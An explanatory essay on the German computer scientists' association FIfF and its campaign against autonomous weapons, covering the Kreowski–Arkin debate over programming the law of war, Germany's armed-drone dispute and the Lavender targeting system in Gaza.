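# FIfF's campaign against autonomous weapons and its links with Stop Killer Robots

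## What FIfF is and why it opposes autonomous weapons

The Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF), in English the Forum of Computer Professionals for Peace and Societal Responsibility, is a German association that has opposed the military use of computing since 1984. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons under international law. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of FIfF's members work with software, and their objection rests partly on what they think software can and cannot do, and partly on an older and simpler opposition to war.

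FIfF is small, with about 700 members according to both its 2021 brochure *Digitalisierung — Frieden — Verantwortung* and *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, its profile on the donation platform Betterplace. The profile lists members' jobs as ranging from IT technician to professor of theoretical computer science, and nobody has to be a computer scientist to join. The office is in Bremen. Donations and membership fees pay for the work, according to a FIfF campaign flyer. The board usually has ten to fifteen people and shapes much of the content, so a statement "by FIfF" is probably the work of a dozen or so active members. Besides weapons, FIfF's agenda includes data protection, video surveillance, sustainability and a network of 32 home-built radiation monitors around two Belgian nuclear plants.

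### Computer scientists and the missiles of 1983

In 1983 millions of West Germans protested against NATO's plan to station nuclear-armed medium-range missiles in their country. Several professions organised separately. Doctors had formed a German section of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1982, and more than 3,000 natural scientists protested at a congress in Mainz in July 1983.

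Computer scientists also feared that a program fault might start a nuclear war that nobody had decided on. Early-warning systems ran on computers, and missiles with short flight times would leave people only minutes to check an alarm. In the summer of 1983, peace groups from university computing departments campaigned under the slogan "Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war". There was also a constitutional complaint against the early-warning and decision systems, and by FIfF's account it was hard to get the profession to discuss it openly. That difficulty was another reason to found a forum. About 200 people founded FIfF in Bonn on 2 June 1984. The date comes from an insider's history, Streibl's *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.* (2009). Some of the founders came from the trade unions and worried about the effect of computers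 on people's jobs.

FIfF was modelled on an American group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Computer scientists at Stanford University and the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto began organising in 1981 and incorporated CPSR in 1983. Their first target was the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme that the US Defense Department launched in 1983 to bring artificial intelligence into military systems. Its showcase projects were a self-driving army vehicle, a software assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for naval commanders. The two kinds of machine that FIfF argues about today, unmanned vehicles and programs that advise officers, were therefore already being planned before FIfF existed. Streibl reports that CPSR sent two representatives to the meeting in Bonn, Alan Borning and Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had written one of the first chatbots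 in the 1960s and then become a well-known critic of his own field. CPSR dissolved in 2013.

CPSR soon took on a second American project, the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space. David Parnas, a software engineer, stopped working on the programme because he thought the system was too complex for anyone to test. If nobody could test it, nobody could control it, and so nobody could be held responsible for what it did. FIfF still honours this argument, and gave Parnas its prize in 2001. Even someone who wanted a missile shield could accept the argument, because it does not depend on pacifism.

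Others at the time were less restrained. At FIfF's third annual conference, in 1986, the computer scientist Hans-Jörg Kreowski gave a talk subtitled "Together into the abyss". The text, reprinted by FIfF's journal in *Informatik und Militär* (Kreowski 2011), opens with an invented radio bulletin, set around 2000, about the on-board computers of seven American battle stations.

### How the association works

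FIfF's main outlet is its quarterly journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, which replaced a typewritten newsletter in 1988. FIfF holds a conference every autumn and documents it in the first issue of the following year. It also issues press statements and appeals, and its members give expert evidence to parliamentary committees. It has also gone to court over a Berlin police zone with secret boundaries, and won on four of five points. Most examples of expert work in the 2021 brochure concern data protection, such as an analysis of the privacy assessment for Germany's Covid warning app. On weapons, FIfF seems to rely more on statements and appeals.

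Articles in the journal FIfF-Kommunikation, including those on weapons by prominent members, are not FIfF positions. For example, the 2014 issue on Cyberpeace included a piece by Günter Müller, who wanted personal data to count as a tradable good. The editor, Stefan Hügel, wrote in that journal's *Editorial* (2014) that the piece was sure to provoke objections in FIfF's own circle.

Four people appear repeatedly in the weapons debate. Kreowski, a theoretical computer scientist from Bremen, chaired FIfF from 2003 to 2009 and was one of the contacts for its 2024 peace memorandum. Hügel, a computer scientist in Frankfurt, has been chair since 2009. Rainer Rehak, who studies the social effects of computing at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, is co-chair and has served as an expert for the Bundestag and the Federal Constitutional Court. Hügel and Rehak held those offices at the October 2026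 conference, where they presented the year's review, *FIfF-Jahresrückblick 2026* (Hügel and Rehak, 2026). Christian Heck has worked with FIfF on armed drones and targeting software.

### From Cyberpeace to killer robots

FIfF's journal covered robotic weapons early. The association devoted its 2008 conference to digital war and peace. The issue that followed, FIfF-Kommunikation (2009), included articles by the British roboticist Noel Sharkey and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann, who both later became prominent in the international campaign against autonomous weapons. The main theme of FIfF-Kommunikation (2011) was "killer robots, cyberwar and co."

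In 2013 FIfF began to call for "Cyberpeace", the name of its campaign against military operations on the internet, which received money from the German foundation Bridge. FIfF argues that intelligence services keep security holes open in order to spy, and that the same holes can be used to sabotage hospitals and waterworks that run on the affected software. It also argues that illegal drone attacks depend on location data obtained by spying on phones and computers, and that computer-assisted operations make it easier to start a war by creating the illusion of a "clean" one.

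Autonomous weapons are nevertheless marginal to this campaign. None of its fourteen political demands, which run from disarmament to the promotion of free software, mentions them by name. In the 2021 brochure, too, FIfF presents the ban on autonomous weapons as something it wants in addition to Cyberpeace. Opposition to combat drones first linked the campaign to autonomous weapons. In the spring of 2013 FIfF co-signed a German appeal against combat drones, which FIfF-Kommunikation's *Cyberpeace* (2013) reprinted with a note that 130 groups supported it. The signatories argued, among other things, that combat drones would encourage the development of autonomous killer robots.

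Hügel opened *Rüstung und Informatik* (2015), an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation on armaments and computing, by calling the subject FIfF's founding theme, "as topical today as in 1984". The issue included FIfF's Cyberpeace appeal, which asked the defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, to give up cyberweapons but did not deal with autonomous weapons. It also printed an open letter, not written by FIfF, in which more than 2,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

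The third was an article by Kreowski, under his own name, on why unmanned weapons concern computer scientists in particular. He wrote that drones also depend on materials research, optics and mechanical engineering, but that their builders would not get far without computing. An on-board computer has to collect and merge the data from every sensor, interpret them and control the weapons, and the command post needs another computer to evaluate the incoming data. Kreowski hoped that computer scientists would refuse to take part wherever they could. It is doubtful how much such refusals would achieve, because by his own account the military wants the same technologies as civilian researchers, including robotics, data fusion and machine intelligence, so the work of a programmer who turns down an arms contract could still end up in a weapon.

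The theme was still on the programme at the October 2026 conference. *Cyberpeace-Slam* (Menninger, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), one of the sessions, included a talk on the state of treaty efforts against killer robots and one by Rehak on AI and target selection. Kreowski was one of the two moderators.

### Four kinds of system

People on all sides of this debate use "autonomous" loosely, and those who disagree often have different machines in mind. TAB, the office that advises the German parliament on technology, tried to clarify the terms in *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020).

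An *automatic weapon* reacts to a fixed trigger in a fixed way, like a landmine that explodes when a certain weight presses on it. An *armed drone* is an unmanned aircraft whose remote operator decides when to fire. The American Reaper, for example, may steer and navigate partly by itself, but a person releases the missile.

Some modern guided missiles come closest to being *autonomous weapons* in the sense used here. TAB explains that, once launched, they can in principle search for targets on their own using stored signatures, patterns typical of a certain kind of object, and attack what matches. A *targeting support system* is a program, not a weapon. It proposes people or places to attack, and a human gives the order. The best-known example is the Israeli military's Lavender, the subject of *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (Rehak, 2026).

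These definitions are imprecise. If autonomy only means working without human supervision, then landmines are autonomous too, as TAB points out. TAB instead treats automatic, automated and autonomous as ranges on a single scale of increasing complexity, with no sharp line between them. In the same report, TAB held that no weapon yet existed that could act purposefully in a complex, changing environment without any human control, but it also described missiles that find their own targets. In 2020 the states negotiating on autonomous weapons had no shared definition. A government that says autonomous weapons do not exist and a campaigner who says armies have had them for years may therefore both be right by their own definitions.

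"Autonomous" also has a philosophical sense, the capacity for moral judgement, which FIfF rejects. FIfF regards artificial intelligence as a tool, never an actor. Kreowski likewise argued in 2015 that an autonomous weapon executes decision procedures that people have programmed, even if no person intervenes at the moment of attack. FIfF therefore holds the people who build and use the weapon responsible.

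Armed forces have practical reasons to want more autonomy in weapons. A remote-controlled drone needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. Sending the signal and waiting for the operator's decision also take time. A weapon that selects its own targets avoids both delays and can operate where communication is cut off, such as under water.

### The law, the talks and the demand

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to any weapon, whether a person or a machine aims it. Attackers must distinguish between military targets and civilians, and may direct attacks only at the former. The civilian harm they expect must not be excessive in relation to the direct military advantage. They must also take precautions by choosing the means that does civilians the least harm, checking as far as feasible that the target is military, and calling off the attack if it turns out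 not to be. These duties fall on people and involve forecasts and comparisons, and the right answer may change between the order and the impact.

Since 2014, the main talks on whether autonomous weapons need their own rules have taken place in Geneva under the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states decide by consensus. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013, wants a treaty on such weapons.

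FIfF wants to ban more than fully autonomous weapons. In the 2021 brochure it called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "including their semi-autonomous precursors", which it said were already in wide use. In *Informatiker:innen für Frieden*, a memorandum published for its fortieth anniversary in 2024, FIfF called for a ban on lethal drones as well as autonomous weapons, which would cover a Reaper even when a human fires its weapons. It also rejected every weapon for which nobody can clearly assign responsibility. It called for an end to the further development of military decision-support systems and a moratorium on artificial intelligence in military systems generally, and it wants targeted killing with the help of AI to count as a war crime.

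That breadth makes FIfF's position consistent but harder to defend as a whole. Someone can oppose weapons that select their own targets and still see nothing wrong with remotely piloted drones, so FIfF needs a separate argument for each part of its position.

FIfF's opponents doubt that software must always fail to follow the law of war, and some expect it to do better than tired or frightened soldiers. They think human approval of each target a machine proposes provides the control that critics ask for, while FIfF thinks people are only signing off on what a program has already decided. Several governments also dispute that only a treaty banning these weapons is enough, and would prefer transparency measures or political declarations.

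## Can software apply the law of war? Kreowski's case and the replies

In a talk in Berlin on 13 December 2018, Hans-Jörg Kreowski explained why he thought nobody could write a program that complies with the law of war. His slides, *Wie autonom sind sogenannte autonome Waffensysteme* (2018), first discuss the word "autonomous", then what programs can and cannot do, and end with a call for a ban. He presented these views as his own, not FIfF's.

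### A word borrowed from people

Military writers mean much less by "autonomous" than philosophers do. Kreowski took his example from a 2015 collection of essays for NATO. Its editors describe autonomous systems as ones that sense, analyse, communicate, plan and decide to reach given goals in a changing environment, so someone other than the system has chosen the goals.

Kreowski added that nobody can yet explain most of the mechanisms behind autonomy in people and animals, whereas engineers build a machine's mechanisms on purpose. A drone may seem to behave like a pilot, but the likeness could be superficial, and nobody can check yet. He accused many developers, and even more "propagandists", of ignoring this difference or deliberately blurring it, though the slides contain no evidence of intent.

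The criticism does not apply to the opponent Kreowski chose, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin writes that to a roboticist, autonomy only means delegating decisions to a machine that a human has programmed beforehand. He leaves questions of free will and moral agency to philosophers and thinks no robot has either. He and Kreowski therefore agree about what the machine is, but disagree about whether it can apply the law of war.

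If an autonomous weapon only executes what people have programmed, as Kreowski had already argued in 2015, then people still decide whom it kills, only earlier. Kreowski accepted this, and argued that making the decision earlier makes it much harder to control. A commander who orders a strike knows something about the situation at the time, while a programmer has to plan for situations that may arise years later and that he will never see.

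This conflicts with the common complaint, which Kreowski also made, that machines will "decide" about life and death. Koch and Schörnig, outside authors writing in FIfF-Kommunikation, called that wording confusing in *Autonome Drohnen* (2017), because a machine does not weigh values or imagine a future as a person does. Kreowski later used more exact wording in a survey of military AI written with Aaron Lye, a computer scientist in Bremen and a FIfF member since 2013. The survey, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs* (Kreowski and Lye, 2023), describes the decision about life and death as one that people make indirectly, during programming.

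### Nothing to check the program against

Large programs almost always contain errors, and Kreowski thought this nearly inevitable in programs that plan and decide. Engineers look for errors by testing a program, simulating its use, or verifying it. Verification means proving mathematically that, for every possible input, a program does what its specification, a written description, requires. A program that sorts names is easy to specify: the output must contain the same names as the input, in alphabetical order.

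All these methods need a specification to compare the program with. Kreowski objected that nobody has one for lawful or ethical conduct, only informal descriptions. The Geneva Conventions are legal texts that lawyers can read in more than one way, and he thought they contained gaps and contradictions.

He overstated this a little, because some rules are precise enough to program. A verifier could prove that a program obeys the rule "Never release a bomb within 500 metres of a hospital marked on the map", provided the map is right. The rule of proportionality between civilian harm and military advantage is much harder to program.

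### A proportionality judgement as a program

Arkin's laboratory has tried to program that rule. Its prototype software checks each attack an unmanned aircraft plans and blocks the ones that break the rules. It ran only in simulation, and Arkin described the work as "baby-steps" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013).

In one scenario, the aircraft finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital just to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The program selects the most effective weapon and tries different release positions. It rejects any position from which the blast would damage the hospital. For the others, it estimates the casualties and the damage to buildings, then selects the position with the lowest total.

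The program then consults a table that grades the military necessity of the attack from 1 to 5 and the civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. At necessity 1 the program may cause no civilian harm, at 2 low harm, at 3 and 4 medium harm, and at 5 high harm. The attack on the convoy is graded 2 for necessity. The program finds a position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. It classes this as low harm and permits the attack.

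Somebody had to settle several things before the simulated aircraft took off:

- how necessary it is to destroy a convoy like this one
- how many deaths still count as "low" harm
- how much a dead civilian adds to the total, compared with a wrecked building
- how certain the program must be that the vehicles are military
- how far from the impact each weapon kills people and damages buildings

Only the last of these is a matter of physics. Arkin's group used hypothetical values, which is reasonable in a demonstration. But if the convoy's necessity drops from 2 to 1, the program forbids the same bomb from the same position. If it rises to 3, the program may kill more people than those in the taxi. The code works correctly each time. A verifier could prove that the program never attacks where the table forbids it, but not that the convoy deserved a 2, because the law of war does not set how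 many taxi passengers may be killed to destroy a truck.

Human commanders have to make the same valuation but seldom write it down. A table at least lets critics see the numbers, which is an advantage of the program. But a commander who hears that the bridge ahead of the convoy has fallen, so that the trucks can no longer get through, may call off the attack. The program will do so only if somebody anticipated this and gave it a way to find out about the bridge.

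### Problems that are impossible or slow to compute

Kreowski also drew on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that follows simple written rules, which Kreowski called a formalised bookkeeper. According to the thesis named after Turing, this machine can compute anything that any computer can. But it cannot solve some precisely stated problems. The best known is deciding, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. No program can answer that correctly in every case, however fast the computer.

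Kreowski's slides differ on whether lawful killing is one of these problems. On one he wrote flatly that ethics cannot be computed or programmed. On a later one he wrote that this was unclear, though non-computability seemed likely to him. The later version is right, because proving that a problem is not computable requires an exact statement of the problem, and Kreowski himself complained that nobody has one for ethics. Turing's result therefore cannot settle the question either way.

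His other argument from theory concerns the time a computer needs to solve a problem. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns. There are about 60 quadrillion possible trips, and each added town multiplies that number. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves all large cases of an NP-hard problem exactly in a reasonable time, so programmers often use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually find a good answer but do not guarantee the best one. Kreowski held that almost all planning and decision problems are NP-hard, and concluded that autonomous weapons would probably kill "heuristically" and "approximately".

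The appeal to NP-hardness is the weakest step in the talk's argument. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many practical cases are far easier. Software has found provably shortest round trips through tens of thousands of points. An approximate answer, such as a slightly longer route, may also be acceptable. Soldiers use rules of thumb too, often cruder ones, so an objection to approximation would also apply to them. In the convoy example, the program has only a few weapons and a limited set of positions to search. The difficulty is that it may lack information about who is in the taxi, which a faster computer would not provide.

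Kreowski and Lye (2021) made better use of the theory in *Künstliche Intelligenz zieht in den Krieg*, their editorial for an issue of FIfF-Kommunikation on AI and war. They turned from single weapons to programs that plan whole campaigns. They wrote that software can only handle what people can model with formal rules on digital data, and that war is neither a calculation nor a game like chess. They asked how supporters of AI war planning imagined it would work. Their question doesn't depend on a theorem about computability, because a general staff lacks the complete rules and clear definition of winning that a chess program has.

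### Arkin's case for robots

Kreowski devoted a single slide to Arkin's claims that machine ethics is possible and desirable, that robots do not panic, and that they can judge orders and refuse them if necessary. Arkin's full argument is stronger than this summary and begins with the conduct of soldiers.

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of the soldiers and 60 per cent of the marines did not agree that they would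 report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Arkin concluded that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people, even trained ones, to obey the law of war in battle.

A robot would lack several of these causes. It does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, even if the enemy destroys it first. It feels no fear and takes no revenge. Arkin also expected robots to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information into the story they already believe. Investigators partly blamed this tendency for the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could have better sensors and combine reports from more sources in less time. A robot working alongside soldiers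 could also record their crimes, and its presence alone might prevent some. Arkin acknowledged that armies might be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse orders.

Arkin expected robots to make mistakes, but thought they would only have to follow the law better than soldiers do, because fewer civilians would then die. If they did, he argued, there might even be a moral duty to use them. He compared this to Human Rights Watch's position that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions in cities. He limited his claim to "bounded morality", his term for correct conduct within the narrow kind of mission a system is designed for, and expected even this to take a long time. In his view, a human would always remain responsible. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards, but thought calls for an outright ban were premature. The US Army Research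 Office funded part of his research.

In a later article in a computing magazine, Arkin called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". This is awkward for critics who reject the robots, because they have to accept human soldiers or propose an alternative. FIfF's alternative is not to fight. Arkin also always prefers peace, but he asks what to do once a war has started. His reasoning appeals to some governments, which, according to TAB, can imagine that autonomous weapons would reduce the risk of war crimes because they would never act out of anger or revenge.

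### Better than which soldiers?

Arkin's evidence does not quite fit his proposal. The survey shows the failings of soldiers in an occupation army fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. But Arkin wrote in 2013 that ethical robots were not a short-term goal for counterinsurgency, and that he had wars between states and narrow missions in mind. In a tank battle in an empty desert, a robot would have less room to improve on soldiers' conduct.

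Some atrocities have causes other than panic or anger. Arkin's own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing and the wish to punish a population. Although a robot has no such wishes, a government that does can fill in the table accordingly. In the prototype, two key holders must approve any change to the rules drawn from the law of war, which protects against a rogue operator but would do little to stop a general staff.

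Arkin's modest standard answers part of Kreowski's objection. Comparing robots with soldiers doesn't require a complete specification of lawful conduct. A panel of military lawyers could review a few hundred attacks by each, without knowing which were which, and count the violations. Such a test is possible in principle, although the lawyers would sometimes disagree and simulated attacks may be a poor guide to real ones. Without the specification Kreowski says is missing, nobody can prove that a weapon is lawful, but tests could still provide evidence that it does better than people.

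Nobody had such evidence when Arkin wrote. He named "daunting problems" that still needed solving, and they resembled Kreowski's objections: turning international law into something a machine can use, telling fighters from civilians, and making clear who is responsible. In 2010 he thought it too early to say whether the project would succeed, but three years later he saw no fundamental scientific barrier. Kreowski, speaking to a Bundestag commission on AI in May 2019, considered it practically impossible to program rules such as the protection of civilians. In *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), he presented this as his professional judgement, which is easier to defend than the flat statement that ethics cannot be computed.

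Among other critics, Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues found in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2018), a report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, that autonomous weapons could not comply with the law of war "for at least the foreseeable future". Koch and Schörnig pointed out that present technical shortcomings do not rule out using the weapons later. A campaign that relied only on such shortcomings would therefore weaken as the software improved.

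In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow reviewed two rounds of debate between Arkin and his critics. He concluded that the ethical case for autonomous targeting, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than the critics had admitted. He still supported a ban, on moral grounds that do not depend on how well the weapons perform.

### Weapons that learn

In 2018 Kreowski described planning and decision procedures that people had written. Many systems in service use such procedures. Kreowski and Lye reported in 2023 that most autonomous systems in NATO forces, including the Patriot and Aegis air defences, followed programmed rules. Both air defences have modes for attacking incoming threats without human approval.

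Engineers train modern image recognition by showing a neural network a very large number of labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. The network can learn to tell a truck from a taxi without a definition of either, which weakens the argument from the missing specification, at least for recognition. Training helps less with proportionality, because the examples would have to be past attacks labelled with the right verdict, and lawyers do not agree on the verdicts.

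In his evidence to the Bundestag commission on machine learning, Kreowski said that most AI methods are hard or impossible to understand and that their behaviour is at best partly predictable. They need many good examples, and as far as he could see, nobody had established whether suitable data existed for military uses such as threat analysis or the use of weapons. He doubted that anyone could independently check such a system's prediction of an enemy attack, and he opposed automatic counter-attacks based on such an analysis because it could be wrong.

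The lack of data now looks less permanent than it did in 2019, since wars fought with drones produce enormous amounts of video. Checking the software is still a problem, because tests on old footage give an average error rate only for similar conditions, and an enemy has every reason to change those conditions.

In November 2021, several FIfF members were among the first to sign an appeal that researchers at Oxford, not FIfF, had started. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021) reprinted it. The signatories called today's algorithms unreliable and opaque in real situations. They also wrote that a machine "sees" a person only as a long list of numbers and does not understand the value of a human life. This second objection is moral and would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

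Verification has become easier. By 2026 AI systems were writing long mathematical proofs that a computer could check line by line, and the same methods can prove things about programs. Kreowski's remark that hardly anyone proves a program correct may soon be out of date. But a proof still needs a specification. Even if an AI system proved that Arkin's program always follows its table, somebody would still have to defend the numbers in that table. A language model can also write a reasoned opinion on whether an attack is proportionate, much as a staff lawyer would, without anyone first turning the law into formal rules, but no proof would show that the opinion was right.

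### Who answers for the mistakes

Kreowski ended by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons and warning that people who develop or use them risk prosecution as war criminals. Arkin would partly agree. He wrote that if somebody uses such a weapon unlawfully, those responsible should be held to account, whether they are scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders or soldiers.

Prosecutors would find it difficult to convict anyone for an autonomous weapon's mistake. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a programmer whose software mistakes a taxi for an army truck usually has neither. The commander may have relied in good faith on a weapon the army had approved. The more unpredictable the weapon is, the easier it is for everyone involved to say they could not have foreseen what it did. Amoroso and colleagues listed accountability among the unsolved problems.

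Koch and Schörnig were less troubled by this. They argued that responsibility is partly a social arrangement, and that a society might agree on who is liable for a robot's errors. They also raised the defenders' question of what good it does to have a culprit for a death that would probably not have happened with the robot. Their own main objection was that nobody knows what happens when two autonomous systems meet, and each might set off the other in a cascade of attacks.

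Liability rules could make a state pay compensation, but they would do less to prevent the next death, because software errors repeat. A soldier's misjudgment is usually his alone, whereas a thousand weapons running the same program can all misjudge the same situation in the same way until somebody notices and corrects the error. This repetition and the missing specification are better reasons for caution than the theory of NP-hardness.

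FIfF members have since raised the question of responsibility about targeting support systems. In *The Myth of "Targeted Killing"*, Rainer Rehak and Christian Heck discuss it in relation to the Israeli system Lavender, drawing on a joint analysis by FIfF and two other German groups.

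## Is human approval enough? Armed drones and target-selection software

In autumn 2020, the German parliament seemed about to let the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, put missiles on remotely piloted drones. Although soldiers would have chosen every target and fired every missile, FIfF opposed the plan in an open letter to members of parliament. Kreowski signed the letter on behalf of the board, so it states FIfF's position and not only his own.

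### The dispute over Heron TP

Germany had leased the drones, five Israeli Heron TPs, for more than a billion euros to use until a planned European drone was ready. When the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats formed their coalition in 2018, they agreed that parliament would decide separately whether to arm the drones, after a thorough legal and ethical assessment. Writing alongside the letter in FIfF-Kommunikation, Kreowski complained that hardly any of this assessment had taken place so far. The Social Democrats, who had the deciding votes, were wavering.

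Supporters of armed drones mainly wanted to protect soldiers. Suppose insurgents ambush a patrol near a village while an unarmed Heron drone circles above. Its crew can watch, but has to call in a jet or artillery, which may come too late or hit more than the attackers. The crew of an armed drone could strike much sooner. Since nobody is shooting at them, they could also take the time to identify the attackers. A human would still decide on every shot.

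The Social Democrats wanted further safeguards: an explicit ban on extrajudicial killings, a categorical rejection of fully automated drones, binding, published rules for using the drones, and psychological care for the crews. They also wanted the crews to work from the country of deployment. Kreowski called these conditions little more than an alibi, partly because the coalition agreement already contained the first two. That was too dismissive, because parliament could have held the army to published rules.

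FIfF answered the argument that armed drones protect soldiers by asking whether soldiers abroad were currently unprotected. If they were, it wrote, all such missions were irresponsible. It added that, to its knowledge, no German soldier had been killed in action in the previous ten years. This was wrong, as attackers killed several in Afghanistan in 2011 and another in 2013. FIfF's other objections were sounder. A Heron TP can operate only where the enemy has no working air defence. The people living beneath it hear and see it for hours, which FIfF called permanent psychological terror. The crew must also rely on images that software has already processed and that are far from clear, so even a human decision may be poorly informed.

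FIfF also described armed drones as a precursor of autonomous ones. It wrote that developers were already working hard on autonomous drones, although it thought nobody could program them to obey the law of war. The government had promised never to use autonomous weapons, but FIfF asked what that promise would be worth once people said that soldiers needed them for protection.

In the ambush, for instance, only an autonomous drone could still attack if the insurgents jammed its radio link. Anyone who thinks that protecting soldiers outweighs other concerns has to explain why it doesn't justify the autonomous drone too. The Social Democrats answered that a human must decide. That rule is clear, and FIfF could only predict that governments would not keep to it.

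The letter was part of a wider campaign. FIfF worked with ten other organisations in the Working Group Against Armed Drones and supported its four demands:

- no weapons for the leased Heron TPs
- an end to the American air base at Ramstein, in western Germany, through which the United States runs drone operations
- an end to the development of the European drone
- the outlawing of lethal autonomous weapons

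### One software update away

The Social Democrats withheld their consent in December 2020, and the question passed to the next coalition. Several FIfF members were among the first signatories of the Oxford researchers' appeal, which reached the new coalition's negotiators on 1 November 2021. In the FIfF-Kommunikation text, the signatories argued that a single software update could turn any modern armed drone into a fully autonomous weapon, and that nobody can prove whether the update has taken place.

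This is a better argument than the prediction in FIfF's letter. An inspector can see a missile under a drone's wing, but not which version of a program will release it. States could therefore check whether others obey a ban on armed drones, while a ban on autonomous ones would depend largely on trust. But states would have to give up a weapon they may lawfully use because they cannot verify that others don't have a different one. The same reasoning would also cover many guided missiles and air defences, which few governments would give up. Making a drone choose its targets reliably would also take more than a simple update, since the signatories themselves called the algorithms unreliable.

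The appeal failed. The new coalition agreed to allow armed drones under "binding and transparent conditions". On 6 April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Bundestag's budget committee approved the purchase of Israeli precision missiles for the Heron TPs. FIfF later complained that this decision disregarded these conditions and excluded civil society.

In April 2025, after about a decade of argument over armed drones, Germany decided to buy large numbers of attack drones that crash into their targets and explode. Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a German group that studies and criticises military policy, reported that the models and makers were secret. He thought it was unclear whether the Bundeswehr had acquired autonomous weapons, because a manufacturer could make a stored drone more autonomous by updating its software.

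A year later, members of parliament asked the government what it had learned from the long dispute over armed drones. The government replied that the armed forces need AI-supported weapons to remain able to defend the country. In its answer, which the Bundestag published as *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026), the government rejects fully autonomous weapons beyond human control but not weapons with autonomous functions under human control.

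FIfF was right about the direction of German policy. Within six years Germany went from having no armed drones to considering AI-supported weapons necessary. But arming the Heron TPs probably contributed little to this change. The war in Ukraine showed how useful small attack drones are and, as Marischka himself noted, how easily an enemy can jam their radio links. The government also still insists on human control, so how much autonomy it will allow depends largely on what it accepts as control.

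### From data to a bombed house

Software that only proposes targets is a harder test of whether human approval is enough than an armed drone is. On 29 April 2024, FIfF, the Working Group and IMI published a joint statement on Israel's Lavender system. Rehak represented FIfF. Heck also helped write the statement and is listed in the English version as representing a project called Ground Zero. The German text, *Targeted ? Killing* (2024), relies on an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Abraham had interviewed Israeli soldiers; the three groups did not investigate the system themselves.

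The process begins with data on almost everyone in Gaza. Rehak listed phone and payment records, movements, social media and family ties in a talk that the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data protection association, summarised in its *Bericht* (2026). The army trained Lavender on records of known militants, and the program scores other people by how closely their behaviour resembles the militants'. Frequent changes of address, for example, can raise the score.

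If the score is high enough, Lavender marks the person, and the mark goes to a military unit. A second program, Where's Daddy?, then tracks the person and reports when he enters his home. The army bombs the house, usually at night and with the family inside, supposedly because people are easiest to find there.

An officer has to approve a marked target before it is bombed. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, intelligence officers admitted to spending about 20 seconds on this, and many checked only that the person was a man. Marischka puts the time at 20 to 60 seconds, during which the officer listened to a recording linked to the target to hear whether the voice was male. The three groups did not mention how brief the checks were in their statement, although this is strong evidence against relying on human approval.

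The Israeli army disputes the account. In a reply quoted by the blogger chorrocks in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, it denied using "an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and called Lavender "simply a database". The paper *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that, according to the army, analysts check whether each target meets the criteria of international law and army directives. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel maintains that a human must always approve an attack and has likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

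Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to examine the program. But the two accounts differ less than they seem, because in both a human approves every target. They differ on how carefully that person checks, and on whether a high score was in practice enough to get someone killed.

### What the figures mean

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence officers manually checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender and found that it had marked about 90 per cent correctly. On some days the list contained up to 37,000 people. If the sample was typical, about 10 per cent of them, or 3,700 people, did not belong there. Common mistakes included relatives and neighbours of militants, police officers, civil defence workers, men with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

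The 3,700 are people wrongly marked, not strikes or deaths, and +972's figures do not show how many of the people on the list the army attacked. The number of wrong marks may also have been higher. The three groups pointed out that the method and legal standards of the check are unknown. Rehak added that on days when the system found no enemies, the army lowered the score needed to make someone a target. A lower threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate from the earlier sample no longer applies.

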